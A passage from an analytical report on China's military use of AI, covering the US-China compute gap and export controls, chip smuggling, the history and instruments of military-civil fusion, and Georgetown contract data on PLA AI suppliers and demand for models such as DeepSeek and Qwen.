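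The deficit probably hurts the PLA most in work that it could divide among thousands of AI agents. In a cyber operation, for example, agents might search millions of lines of code for flaws, test each one and try again when an attack fails. A force with seven times the compute could run about seven times as many agents of the same kind, and would probably find more flaws before the other side fixed them. Large-scale wargaming and weapons design could be divided among agents in the same way. Parrack argues that as AI improves, extra compute increasingly becomes extra manpower, including for the military. If so, the compute gap will matter more to the PLA in a few years than it does now.

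National totals don't show how much of this compute each military can use. Commercial customers use most of the capacity in both countries. AI chips are so scarce in China that Huawei has put off selling its own abroad (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The party could give the PLA priority, which would probably provide enough compute for everything except the largest agent teams and training runs.

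### American export controls through November 2026

The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC and kept EUV machines out of China. Washington has changed the rules many times since:

- In October 2022 and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Controls on HBM followed in December 2024.
- In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.
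- In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. In November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the change for a year, to 9 November 2026. China suspended its new rare-earth controls in exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.
- In January 2026 the department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It began to decide case by case, under strict conditions that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes.
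- In June 2026 it extended controls to some advanced AI models and treated remote use of them as a controlled release. The department had previously advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out.

Until November 2026 these controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't import an Nvidia chip could rent one in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. A rule to stop this took effect on 19 November. The exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it has the chips. The threshold, given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final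 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), works out to roughly 750 H100 chips across a data centre or a linked group of data centres. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign chip factories and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. The threshold seems well suited to stopping frontier training, but it would do less to stop a PLA front company from renting a few hundred chips, which would be enough for a good deal of staff work. Other American rules restrict dealings with companies linked to the PLA, but they work only if the seller discovers the link.

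### Smuggling and the PLA's demand for Nvidia chips

Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China vary widely. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that a Reuters review found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects using them. A business commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the value of the chips at $10 billion. If either sum had been spent entirely on B300s at about $40,000 each, it would have bought between 190,000 and 625,000 H100-equivalents, or 21 to 71 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026. This is only a rough guide, since some of the money probably paid for older chips or other equipment.

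Nvidia also sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China in one quarter of 2026 before it stopped shipping them, according to *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, along with six other Southeast Asian entities.

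Most of these chips probably went to commercial users. Some of the best public evidence of the PLA's own demand comes from its purchasing documents. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses them to argue for tighter limits. The paper is part of a project that reviewed thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission devoted chapter 8 of its November 2026 report to China's effort to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Press accounts quote the report as accusing "China" of evading controls to get the semiconductors that "underpin its intelligentization drive". The accounts themselves go a little further, saying that China's military is seeking Nvidia's best chips. PLA demand for these chips is easy to believe, given the weaknesses of the Chinese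 alternatives.

Small-scale chip smuggling matters more for China's military than for its AI industry. A few thousand smuggled chips would barely change China's position in training frontier models, but they could equip hundreds of PLA headquarters.

### Whether controls slow the PLA or speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Supporters of export controls point to Huawei's output. In June 2026, Feith told Congress that, by one estimate, Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI compute as the United States that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicted that the best American chips would go from about 5 times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful by 2027, and Epoch AI's more recent estimate is almost the same. The commission attributes the compute gap "largely" to export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that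 strict enforcement, including an end to H200 licences, would widen the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times.

Opponents, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and lose the chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but some independent evidence supports the argument. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 per cent. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese-made lithography machine of the older type. American Affairs describes heavy pressure on Chinese toolmakers to support an AI industry that needs no American hardware. Epoch AI's modelling projects that Nvidia's usable HBM supply will be 73 times that of Huawei's Chinese suppliers in 2026 and 11 times in 2028.

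The market-share figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if Washington bars Nvidia from selling, Chinese companies' share rises even if they make no more chips than before. China also set out to lead the world in semiconductors in 2014, years before the main controls, so it would have spent heavily on the industry anyway. Controls probably made the effort more urgent, but nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without them. Chan's view, that controls slow China now and may speed up its chip industry over the longer run, fits the evidence better than either side's simpler version.

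Even rapid growth in Huawei's output wouldn't bring parity with Nvidia soon. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But that would be at least half of Nvidia's 2026 output, and far more than the PLA would need for command posts and drones. Export controls could therefore keep China well behind in total computing power while having less and less effect on most of its military's uses of AI.

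### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which is almost the reverse of the American approach in June. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and future open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

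The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until it issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The exemptions suggest that Beijing wants foreigners to keep using Chinese open-weight models, but also wants the power to hold back any model or technique it later considers strategically valuable.

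## State arms makers and the policy of military-civil fusion

Commercial companies design most of China's AI chips and models, but the PLA buys most of its weapons from about ten state-owned groups. Military-civil fusion is meant to connect the two. It matters more for AI than it did for tanks or missiles, because in AI the civilian companies are ahead.

### The state arms makers and their laboratories

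The largest groups divide the market by type of weapon. AVIC makes aircraft, AECC makes engines, CSSC makes warships and NORINCO makes land weapons. CASC and CASIC make missiles, and CASC also makes most of China's space rockets and satellites. CETC makes radars, electronic-warfare equipment and command systems.

The PLA is the main military customer of China's state arms makers but doesn't own them. A government commission holds the state's shares, and the party chooses the top managers. A civilian agency, the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), regulates the industry. If a project runs late, the PLA can complain or withhold orders, but it can't dismiss the managers.

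Research institutes inside the groups do much of the design work. CETC has more than 40 of them. Its 14th Institute, in Nanjing, specialises in radar. Its 28th, also in Nanjing, is one of the more important institutes for military AI because it builds command systems. Some institutes also have large civilian businesses. Hikvision, one of the world's biggest makers of surveillance cameras, grew out of CETC's 52nd Institute.

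The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national network of about 100 institutes, does research for the government and is not part of the arms groups. Its Institute of Automation works on AI, including software that plays wargames. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023) describes a 2018 agreement between the academy and the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences on joint research and training. Kania adds that the results of such partnerships are hard to evaluate.

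Seven universities, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", train many of the industry's engineers. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees all seven, and the US Commerce Department restricts exports to them.

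Military work goes well beyond these seven. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Washington think tank CNAS, found that several hundred Chinese universities do defence research, take military money or teach military students. Their involvement varies widely. Tsinghua University does classified research, while another university in the count might only teach a few officers.

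### How a requirement becomes a weapon

Suppose the air force wants a radar with AI software that can tell small drones from birds. The PLA publishes little about individual programmes, but the standard route has five stages:

1. The air force's equipment department writes the requirement, such as the range and the acceptable number of false alarms. The CMC's Equipment Development Department checks it against the other services' plans and approves it. The largest programmes go to the CMC itself.
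2. Research institutes propose designs, and the PLA picks one, perhaps from CETC's 14th Institute. The PLA pays for development out of its equipment budget. SASTIND can pay for the laboratories and production lines.
3. The institute builds prototypes. Military representatives, who are PLA officers stationed with the supplier, inspect the work.
4. A PLA test base runs trials, and a military committee certifies that the design meets the requirement. From then on the design is frozen.
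5. A CETC factory makes the radar. The air force orders and pays for each batch, and the military representatives check the supplier's costs and accept the finished equipment.

This suits hardware that stays the same for twenty years, but it works less well for AI software, which its developers may want to retrain every few weeks as new kinds of drone appear. In principle, each new version would need to be certified again.

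The pricing rules also discouraged innovation. Under rules from 1996, a supplier could generally charge its approved costs plus 5 per cent. If a radar cost 100 million yuan to make, CETC would earn 5 million. If its engineers found a way to make the same radar for 80 million, the PLA would save 21 million yuan, but CETC would earn only 4 million.

American law bans contracts that pay a supplier a percentage of whatever it spends, because they reward it for spending more. The Pentagon's cost-plus contracts normally fix the fee in dollars at the start, which protects an inefficient supplier but doesn't reward it for each extra dollar it spends. In the late 2010s China began to introduce target prices that let suppliers keep part of any saving. The IISS found that the PLA has forced prices down, which suggests that its buyers now bargain harder, although a lower price doesn't in itself reward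 a better design.

There was little competition to make up for bad pricing. In 1999 the government split five big defence corporations into ten to make them compete, but it merged the two aircraft groups in 2008 and the two shipbuilding groups in 2019. Design institutes within a group sometimes compete. The J-20 stealth fighter came out of a contest between institutes in Chengdu and Shenyang, but both belonged to the same aircraft group, so the group would get the work whichever institute won.

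### From Deng's factories to Xi's commission

The idea of joining the military and civilian economies is much older than Xi. Small Wars Journal's *China's Telecom Forward Base* (2026) traces it to directives from Mao Zedong in 1956 and to a sixteen-character slogan of Deng Xiaoping's from 1982 about combining military and commercial development. Under Deng, the military budget was shrinking, so the policy mostly meant that arms factories made civilian goods, including motorcycles and household appliances. Chinese officials call this movement of technology and workers from the military economy to the civilian one "spin-off". For AI, the military needs the reverse, "spin-on", in which it adopts civilian technology.

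Military-civil fusion, then called civil-military integration, became a strategy for modernising the PLA in the 1990s, according to NDU Press (2019). It brought in few private companies. CNAS found that they struggled to raise capital for defence work, and that PLA leaders kept buying from state arms makers, sometimes because of graft, even when a private supplier may have had something better.

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, called for a Chinese path of "military-civil fusion" at the party congress of 2007. The earlier term, "integration" (*jiehe*), suggests two economies that cooperate, while "fusion" (*ronghe*) suggests a single economy that serves both military and civilian purposes. Hu's government didn't give anyone the authority to bring this about, and in 2015 China still had separate bodies to coordinate weapons production, support services for the military, officer training at civilian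 universities, and mobilisation.

Xi made fusion a national strategy that year. In July 2016 the party, the government and the CMC jointly issued an opinion on developing the economy and national defence together. The central commission was formed in January 2017, with Xi as its head and the premier as one of his deputies, and the party wrote fusion into its constitution that October. Provinces and cities then created their own versions of the commission. The industry ministry and several CMC departments also set up fusion offices, and Kania found it hard to tell how well these bodies coordinated.

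Xi's government had less success with legislation. The national legislature put a fusion law on its agenda in 2012 and introduced a draft in 2018, but it had stalled by the time Kania testified in 2023. One probable reason is that officials hadn't settled basic questions, such as who owns an invention that a company develops with the military.

CNAS sees all this activity as evidence of weakness, since leaders wouldn't have needed a new commission if the old barriers were gone. That argument seems right about the situation in 2017, but it is less useful for judging what the commission has achieved since.

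### Why the phrase became rarer

China's government promoted military-civil fusion openly in the mid-2010s through policy documents, trade fairs and published research. Foreign governments saw this publicity and began to treat Chinese companies and universities as possible suppliers to the PLA. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, reports that the Chinese authorities censored the term in 2019, after which it largely disappeared from public view.

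Officials now mostly use a longer phrase, the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Xi first used it at a meeting of the fusion commission in 2017. Cheung searched five major Chinese media and defence outlets and found fewer than 20 mentions a year on average from 2017 to 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023. Mentions jumped mainly because Xi discussed the concept with military delegates to the national legislature that March.

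The new phrase covers more than technology. The priorities Xi gave the delegates included scientific self-reliance, stronger defence supply chains, larger strategic reserves and closer coordination between economic and military planning. Under such a system, officials would plan ports, fuel reserves and chip factories partly around the PLA's wartime needs.

Cheung calls the integrated system a bigger and bolder successor to fusion. Kania treats it as the result that fusion was always meant to produce. According to Task & Purpose, an American military news site, the Pentagon thinks Chinese leaders have made fusion part of the broader concept. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because the same commission under Xi oversees both fusion and the integrated system.

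China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has a chapter on military-civil fusion. In the English version from WKO, Austria's economic chamber, the chapter's title uses the new phrase, and "military-civil fusion" never appears in the chapter. It still calls for compatible military and civilian standards, shared resources and a better channel for the PLA to adopt civilian technology. Small Wars Journal says the two previous plans named fusion. But the passage Kania quotes from the 2021 plan already uses "military-civil S&T collaboration" instead, which fits Cheung's date for the censorship. Either way, how often officials use the old phrase is now a poor measure of the policy.

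### What the policy consists of

A private company needs three licences to do serious defence work, covering weapons research and production, fitness as a PLA contractor, and the ability to keep secrets. The government stopped requiring a separate quality certificate because companies found the process slow and expensive. About 1,000 private companies held the weapons licence in 2016, and about 2,300 held the contractor qualification in 2018. These are different permits, so the figures don't show that participation doubled.

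The licensing rules exclude some of the companies the PLA might most want to work with. CNAS found that a company with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong or Macau, couldn't get the necessary licences, although officials might make exceptions. Many of China's most successful technology companies grew with foreign capital. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 left the American stock market and relisted in China, apparently to show that it was loyal enough for national security work.

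Public tenders are meant to tell outside companies what the PLA wants, which they often had no way of knowing. In 2015 the Equipment Development Department opened a website for requirements and procurement notices. Two years later the CMC's science and technology commission set up a "rapid response" group in Shenzhen to find commercial technology that could be delivered quickly. The group later opened branches in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi, and has supported work on drone swarms, among other things. According to Kania, companies at first didn't understand the military's requirements or its buying process. Buyers can also publish a notice and still choose a supplier they already know, so contract data are a better test of whether the market has opened.

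The headline figures for the state investment funds are the largest and perhaps the least reliable. CNAS counted more than 35 fusion funds that expected to raise a total of 447 billion yuan, or about $68.5 billion. In her 2023 testimony, Kania put the money dedicated to fusion between about 2016 and 2020 at "tens of billions" of yuan, less than a quarter as much. The two figures may measure different things, since a fund can miss its announced target. CNAS also found signs that some funds didn't spend what they raised and that some may have claimed more than they had. Others may have passed the money back to the state arms makers, which would defeat the funds' purpose.

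Shared laboratories let civilian researchers work on military problems without becoming arms suppliers. In 2016 the PLA's Naval Engineering University joined two cable companies and a civilian university in setting up a laboratory for undersea optical networks. Baidu, the internet search company, ran a joint laboratory with CETC that reportedly worked on AI for command and control. Much more is publicly known about the opening of these laboratories than about what they have produced.

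Common standards probably matter as much. If the army and a commercial drone maker specify different connectors, batteries or data formats, the company has to redesign its product before it can sell to the army, and a small order may not cover the cost. The government issued a plan to remove conflicts between military and civilian standards in 2018, followed by another document in 2019. The 2026 five-year plan still includes the goal of making the two sets of standards work together.

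Cities and provinces run their own fusion zones to bring companies, scientists and military customers together. Hainan's zone specialises in deep-sea technology. Tianjin has a fusion centre for AI that works with the Academy of Military Sciences and sits beside a national supercomputing centre. An industry alliance in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, has about 600 members. But "fusion" is a popular label, and local officials have good reason to apply it to projects they already wanted. Kania expects that many zones duplicate each other, and that the waste is probably greater than Americans would tolerate.

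The PLA also needs people who understand AI, and the state arms makers compete for them with better-paid commercial jobs. For years the PLA paid students at civilian universities who promised to serve as officers, but it stopped recruiting school leavers for the scheme in 2017. It now hires more civilians directly, including at the Academy of Military Sciences, which has an AI research centre. It also uses contests to find talent. In 2016 the army began an annual competition for unmanned ground vehicles, and the Rocket Force has sponsored one for software that recognises objects in images, which could help missiles find targets. Winning a contest doesn't bring a production order, and the winning company may lack the licences to accept one.

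Mobilisation planning is meant to let the PLA use civilian equipment and workers in a crisis. Shanghai had a militia unit with drones by 2015, mainly for reconnaissance, and planners have discussed recruiting AI technicians and e-sports players. The largest civilian assets are ships. The state shipping company COSCO owns 464 container vessels, and the Institute for the Study of War (2026) says that China can conscript the company to support military efforts. The PLA has practised loading armoured vehicles onto civilian ferries, but neither the ferry crews nor the militias have done their jobs under fire.

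Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, argues that the 2026 plan's repetition of old policies shows how little they had achieved. This is suggestive, but Chinese five-year plans often repeat themselves. The plan's promise of "green channels", fast routes for advanced civilian technology, is better evidence, because the PLA would hardly need them if the ordinary route were working. In 2019 the PLA's own newspaper complained that fusion was slow or stalled in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still simplifying the licences. Tang nevertheless thinks this plan could work better than earlier ones, because the government has issued detailed regulations alongside it and recent purges have made officers more afraid to ignore instructions.

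### Does civilian technology reach the PLA?

American officials have often described fusion as though it already worked. In 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Farrow), published in a US Air Force journal, says the strategy lets Beijing "rapidly and efficiently" turn investment in technology into military uses. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025), a US Marine Corps study, credits fusion with speeding up the PLA's modernisation.

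Kania and Laskai made the best-known case for the opposite view in a report for CNAS. They called fusion mainly an aspiration and found that the PLA remained cut off from much of China's commercial technology sector. They cited Chinese experts' estimates that only 2 per cent of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. They also found no law that specifically required companies to take part, although China's broader security laws impose vague duties to help the state.

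Part of the disagreement is about the difference between what the party could do and what it routinely does. The sceptics accept that the party could force a company to hand over an invention. In a related article, CNAS (2021) also acknowledged that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But building a weapon can require thousands of suppliers to work together for years, and seizing one company's designs doesn't secure that cooperation.

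The 2 per cent figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most high-tech companies in any country have nothing to sell to an army, and a few good suppliers could matter more than hundreds of minor ones. Kania made this point herself in 2023. By then she thought China's effort would probably exceed comparable American initiatives in scope and scale, and that it had made more headway in new industries than in traditional defence sectors. She still expected it to fall short of true fusion.

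Some evidence for the stronger view is also weak. Small Wars Journal argues that fusion has turned the world's telecom networks into a forward base for the PLA and China's main civilian intelligence service. Its chief example is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that breached at least nine American telecom companies. But by the article's own account, such campaigns exploit flaws in routers and rely heavily on old, unpatched devices. Skilled hackers could do that without help from a Chinese equipment maker.

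Both sides wrote mainly about companies that cooperate with the PLA, but the PLA can use an open-weight model without its developer's cooperation. The claim that civilian technology reaches the PLA is therefore close to the truth for published software, although any other military can download the same software. The claim is much less accurate for later work, such as training the model on secret sensor data, connecting it to a missile unit's network and testing it. That work requires engineers with clearances and access to the equipment, so the barriers described by the sceptics still apply.

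How many Chinese laboratories work for the PLA, and how openly, affects American policy. If any laboratory might be involved, the safest course is to cut most scientific ties. If involvement is limited and often public, Washington can restrict only the institutions that do military work. In May 2020 the Trump administration barred some Chinese students and researchers whose universities supported military-civil fusion, which it defined as acquiring and diverting foreign technology. CNAS objected that this definition describes technology transfer in general and has little to do with the Chinese policy's main purpose.

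### What China borrowed from the United States

Many of the policy's instruments resemble American ones. Kania stressed both the parallels and the differences in an earlier article for The Strategy Bridge, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*.

| Purpose | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace special military standards with commercial ones | Pentagon directive, 1994 | National standards plan, 2018 |
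| Invest in companies with useful technology | In-Q-Tel, 1999 | Fusion funds, mostly since 2015 |
| Find new ideas through contests | DARPA's driverless-vehicle race, 2004 | Army contest for unmanned vehicles, 2016 |
| Bring in commercial technology quickly | Defense Innovation Unit, 2015 | Rapid-response group, 2017 |

The United States reformed its defence purchasing in the 1990s because the Pentagon could no longer afford a large separate defence industry after the Cold War. The Pentagon bought more commercial products, and Congress simplified the purchasing rules. The Pentagon also encouraged its contractors to merge, and the number of major aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5. This left the United States with a milder version of the concentration that China was trying to break up.

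Chinese experts still regard the United States as the country with the highest level of military-civil fusion, and use the same Chinese term for the American practice. CNAS agrees that the American record is better, citing the integrated circuit, GPS, the internet and stealth. But GPS and the internet began as military projects before spreading to civilians, and stealth came from established defence contractors. These examples show that the Pentagon is good at funding new technology, but they are weaker evidence that it is good at adopting what civilian companies have already built, as both militaries now have to do with AI.

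Military-civil fusion differs most from American policy in its scope. The United States has separate programmes, each with its own law and budget, and no body that plans ports, universities and investment funds around military needs. American mobilisation schemes are also narrower, but the military has used some of them. Airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet agree to carry troops and cargo in an emergency in return for government business in peacetime. The Pentagon has called on them three times, for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the evacuation of Kabul.

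## Who sells AI to the Chinese military

The best public evidence on whether civilian companies sell AI to the PLA comes from contract notices. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET collected 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024. Among the organisations that won more than one contract, private companies won the most contracts, but state arms makers won the most money. The notices may not show whose language models the PLA uses, because it can install a model without buying anything from the company that trained it.

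### How Georgetown found and sorted the suppliers

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied award notices. Some announced the result of a competition, and others a sole-source purchase, in which the buyer deals with only one supplier. Most of the buyers were PLA units, and a few were state arms makers.

The researchers searched for notices with Chinese keywords such as "machine learning", "swarm" and "target recognition". They then tested each notice by applying a second set of keywords to its project title and by having an OpenAI model judge it against a definition of an AI-related purchase. A person decided only when the two tests disagreed. The researchers also used the model to extract winners, prices and bidders, and checked some of its output by hand.

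The study's definition of an AI contract leaves out medical systems but includes data collection and any hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI. Its keywords for contract titles include "drone", "server" and "simulation". Some of the contracts may therefore be for training simulators or camera drones with very little AI.

In all, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 439 that won at least two, which became 338 once they had credited subsidiaries' contracts to parent organisations. They used websites and business registrations to put each one into a category:

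- A state-owned enterprise reports that the state owns it, or that a state-owned company oversees it.
- A research institution is a university or laboratory that no state-owned company oversees.
- A non-traditional vendor is a company that doesn't report state ownership.

American officials also use the term "non-traditional", but they apply it to firms that don't usually work in defence, regardless of who owns them. The Chinese figures therefore can't be compared directly with American ones.

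### Many small contracts and a few large ones

The table covers the 338 repeat winners. The number of state-owned enterprises and their contract count are calculated from the study's other figures.

| | Organisations | Contracts | Known value | Average contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-traditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
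| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Non-traditional vendors made up 72 per cent of the repeat winners and won almost half of that group's contracts. But most earned little from this work, and the average non-traditional vendor made about $415,000 over two years. State-owned enterprises took 63 per cent of the known contract value. Research institutes inside the state groups won $132.9 million, more than all 243 non-traditional vendors combined.

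Eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. CETC, CASC and NORINCO led the state firms. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and the Seven Sons universities won 114.

These figures leave out the 1,222 organisations that won only once, which McFaul and colleagues didn't classify. By subtraction, they won about $148 million. If all were private, private companies' total would rise to about $249 million, slightly more than the state firms won. The state firms' lead in money is therefore clear only among repeat winners.

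McFaul and colleagues call the non-traditional vendors an "emerging" class and suggest that Beijing may have had some success in bringing competition into its defence industry. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017, when Xi's government was promoting military-civil fusion most openly. But the study has no figures from before 2023, so it can't show that private companies' share has grown. China's technology industry as a whole is also young, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the fusion policy is responsible for the vendors' emergence.

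The study weakens the older view that private companies play only a small part in defence work. The estimate that only 2 per cent of private high-tech companies do such work could still be right, because a few hundred companies can win a large share of the PLA's smaller AI contracts.

### Why similar success rates don't show equal competition

Non-traditional vendors bid on 1,254 contracts and won 764, or 61 per cent. Research institutions also won 61 per cent of their bids, and state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition, at least for the contracts in the dataset.

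They also warn that the bid data are incomplete, because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. If private companies finish fourth or lower more often than state firms do, their real success rate is lower than 61 per cent.

A further problem is that the success rates cover only organisations that won at least twice, which excludes 2,229 bidders that never won. Most of those may well have been private. The groups also seem to compete for different work, since state firms' contracts are more than four times as large on average. Similar success rates are therefore weak evidence of who would win if both bid for the same contract. For major weapons, state firms still have considerable protection from competition.

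### What the public notices leave out

The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 per cent. Their known value rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The comparison starts in May because the dataset lacks some of the notices from January to April 2023. The dataset also has no classified contracts.

Only 2,090 of the 2,857 notices give a value, and those add up to $535.5 million. That is about 0.16 per cent of SIPRI's estimate of China's military spending in 2025 alone. The PLA almost certainly spends far more on AI through secret contracts and within larger weapons programmes, where it may not buy the software separately. State arms makers run most of those programmes, so the public notices probably overstate private companies' share of the total.

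Some of these companies are also only loosely "private", because the classification depends on what each one reports about itself. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that won six contracts, counts as a non-traditional vendor, but a former senior engineer at an AVIC design institute founded it, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi have invested heavily in it. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this sale as one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state groups supplied a complete military system.

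### CETC, the largest state supplier

CETC won 90 of the 155 contracts it bid for, more than any other state firm. Its 54th Institute won seven, including a drone-control simulator and a software module for combining data. Its 28th Institute, which works on command systems in Nanjing, won five. One of those five was a $5.1 million contract for a system to gather and use large amounts of data, worth 30 times the average non-traditional vendor's contract.

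CETC already makes many of the radars and command systems that the software has to connect, so a software start-up would struggle to match CETC's advantage in combining data.

### iFlytek Digital and the speech business

iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any non-traditional vendor. One was for a system to process and translate speech, and another was for decision-support software. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a leading Chinese speech-recognition company that also helped build a mass voice-surveillance system for the Chinese government.

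iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary in 2021, but the new owners' ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. The two companies are therefore legally separate but still closely linked. iFlytek Digital's success is a fairly clear case of spin-on. The same basic technology can transcribe a business meeting or an intercepted radio call, although the military version needs recordings that a commercial developer wouldn't normally have.

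### Shanxi 100 Trust, which installs DeepSeek

The Georgetown data end just before DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. Cheung and Lau (2025) examined later notices for the Jamestown Foundation in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. They found dozens of documents from a six-month period requesting tools based on DeepSeek's models. The documents came from a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts.

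One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private computer company. It sells servers built mainly on Huawei processors rather than developing leading models itself, and it is eligible to work on classified projects. Cheung and Lau found that much of its revenue appears to come from defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan (10 million yuan is about $1.4 million). It supplies AI hardware to CASC, a state arms maker, as well as to the PLA.

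In February 2026 the Cyberspace Force's procurement department banned 100 Trust from all military contracts for a year for submitting false bidding documents. The company has 266 employees, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), a reprint of policy analyst Charles Sun's article for The Diplomat. Sun argues that small companies win this work because they can adapt a free model quickly, and that the rush for contracts also gives them a reason to exaggerate what they can do.

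The explanation is plausible, but one penalty can't show how common the problem is. In this case a PLA buyer did catch the false documents, although possibly after awarding other contracts to the same company. Sun's claim that private firms do "most of the delivering" goes beyond the evidence. State firms won more money in the Georgetown data, and award notices don't record whether firms delivered anything.

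### Universities as suppliers

Universities made up 51 of the 55 research institutions that won at least two contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua won seven. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong published a study of automated "kill webs" for combat at sea. Six days later, the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to put the idea into practice, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

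Some of the other universities are harder for a foreign partner to recognise as military suppliers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that working with them would help the PLA. It rated 29 of the 51 "high" or "very high" and gave the other 22 a lower rating or none. East China Normal University, which the institute rated "low", won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles analyse their surroundings.

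### What Congress found about DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Zhipu

PLA buyers often name the commercial model they want. A Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't reply to Reuters' questions. CSET has since found requests for iFlytek's models as well.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a longer account. Their inquiry was mainly about American companies that use Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), but they also looked at PLA purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of the notices:

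- In October 2024 a buyer wanted GLM, made by the Beijing company Zhipu, on a military office network.
- In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that would use both Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May 2026 it asked for comments on a project to build software and AI agents on a network with no internet access. The project named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models.
- In July 2026 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise attacks. A separate notice that month sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records.

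The committees didn't identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, but the notices suggest that buyers have stayed interested, have looked to more developers, and care a lot about running the models on their own networks.

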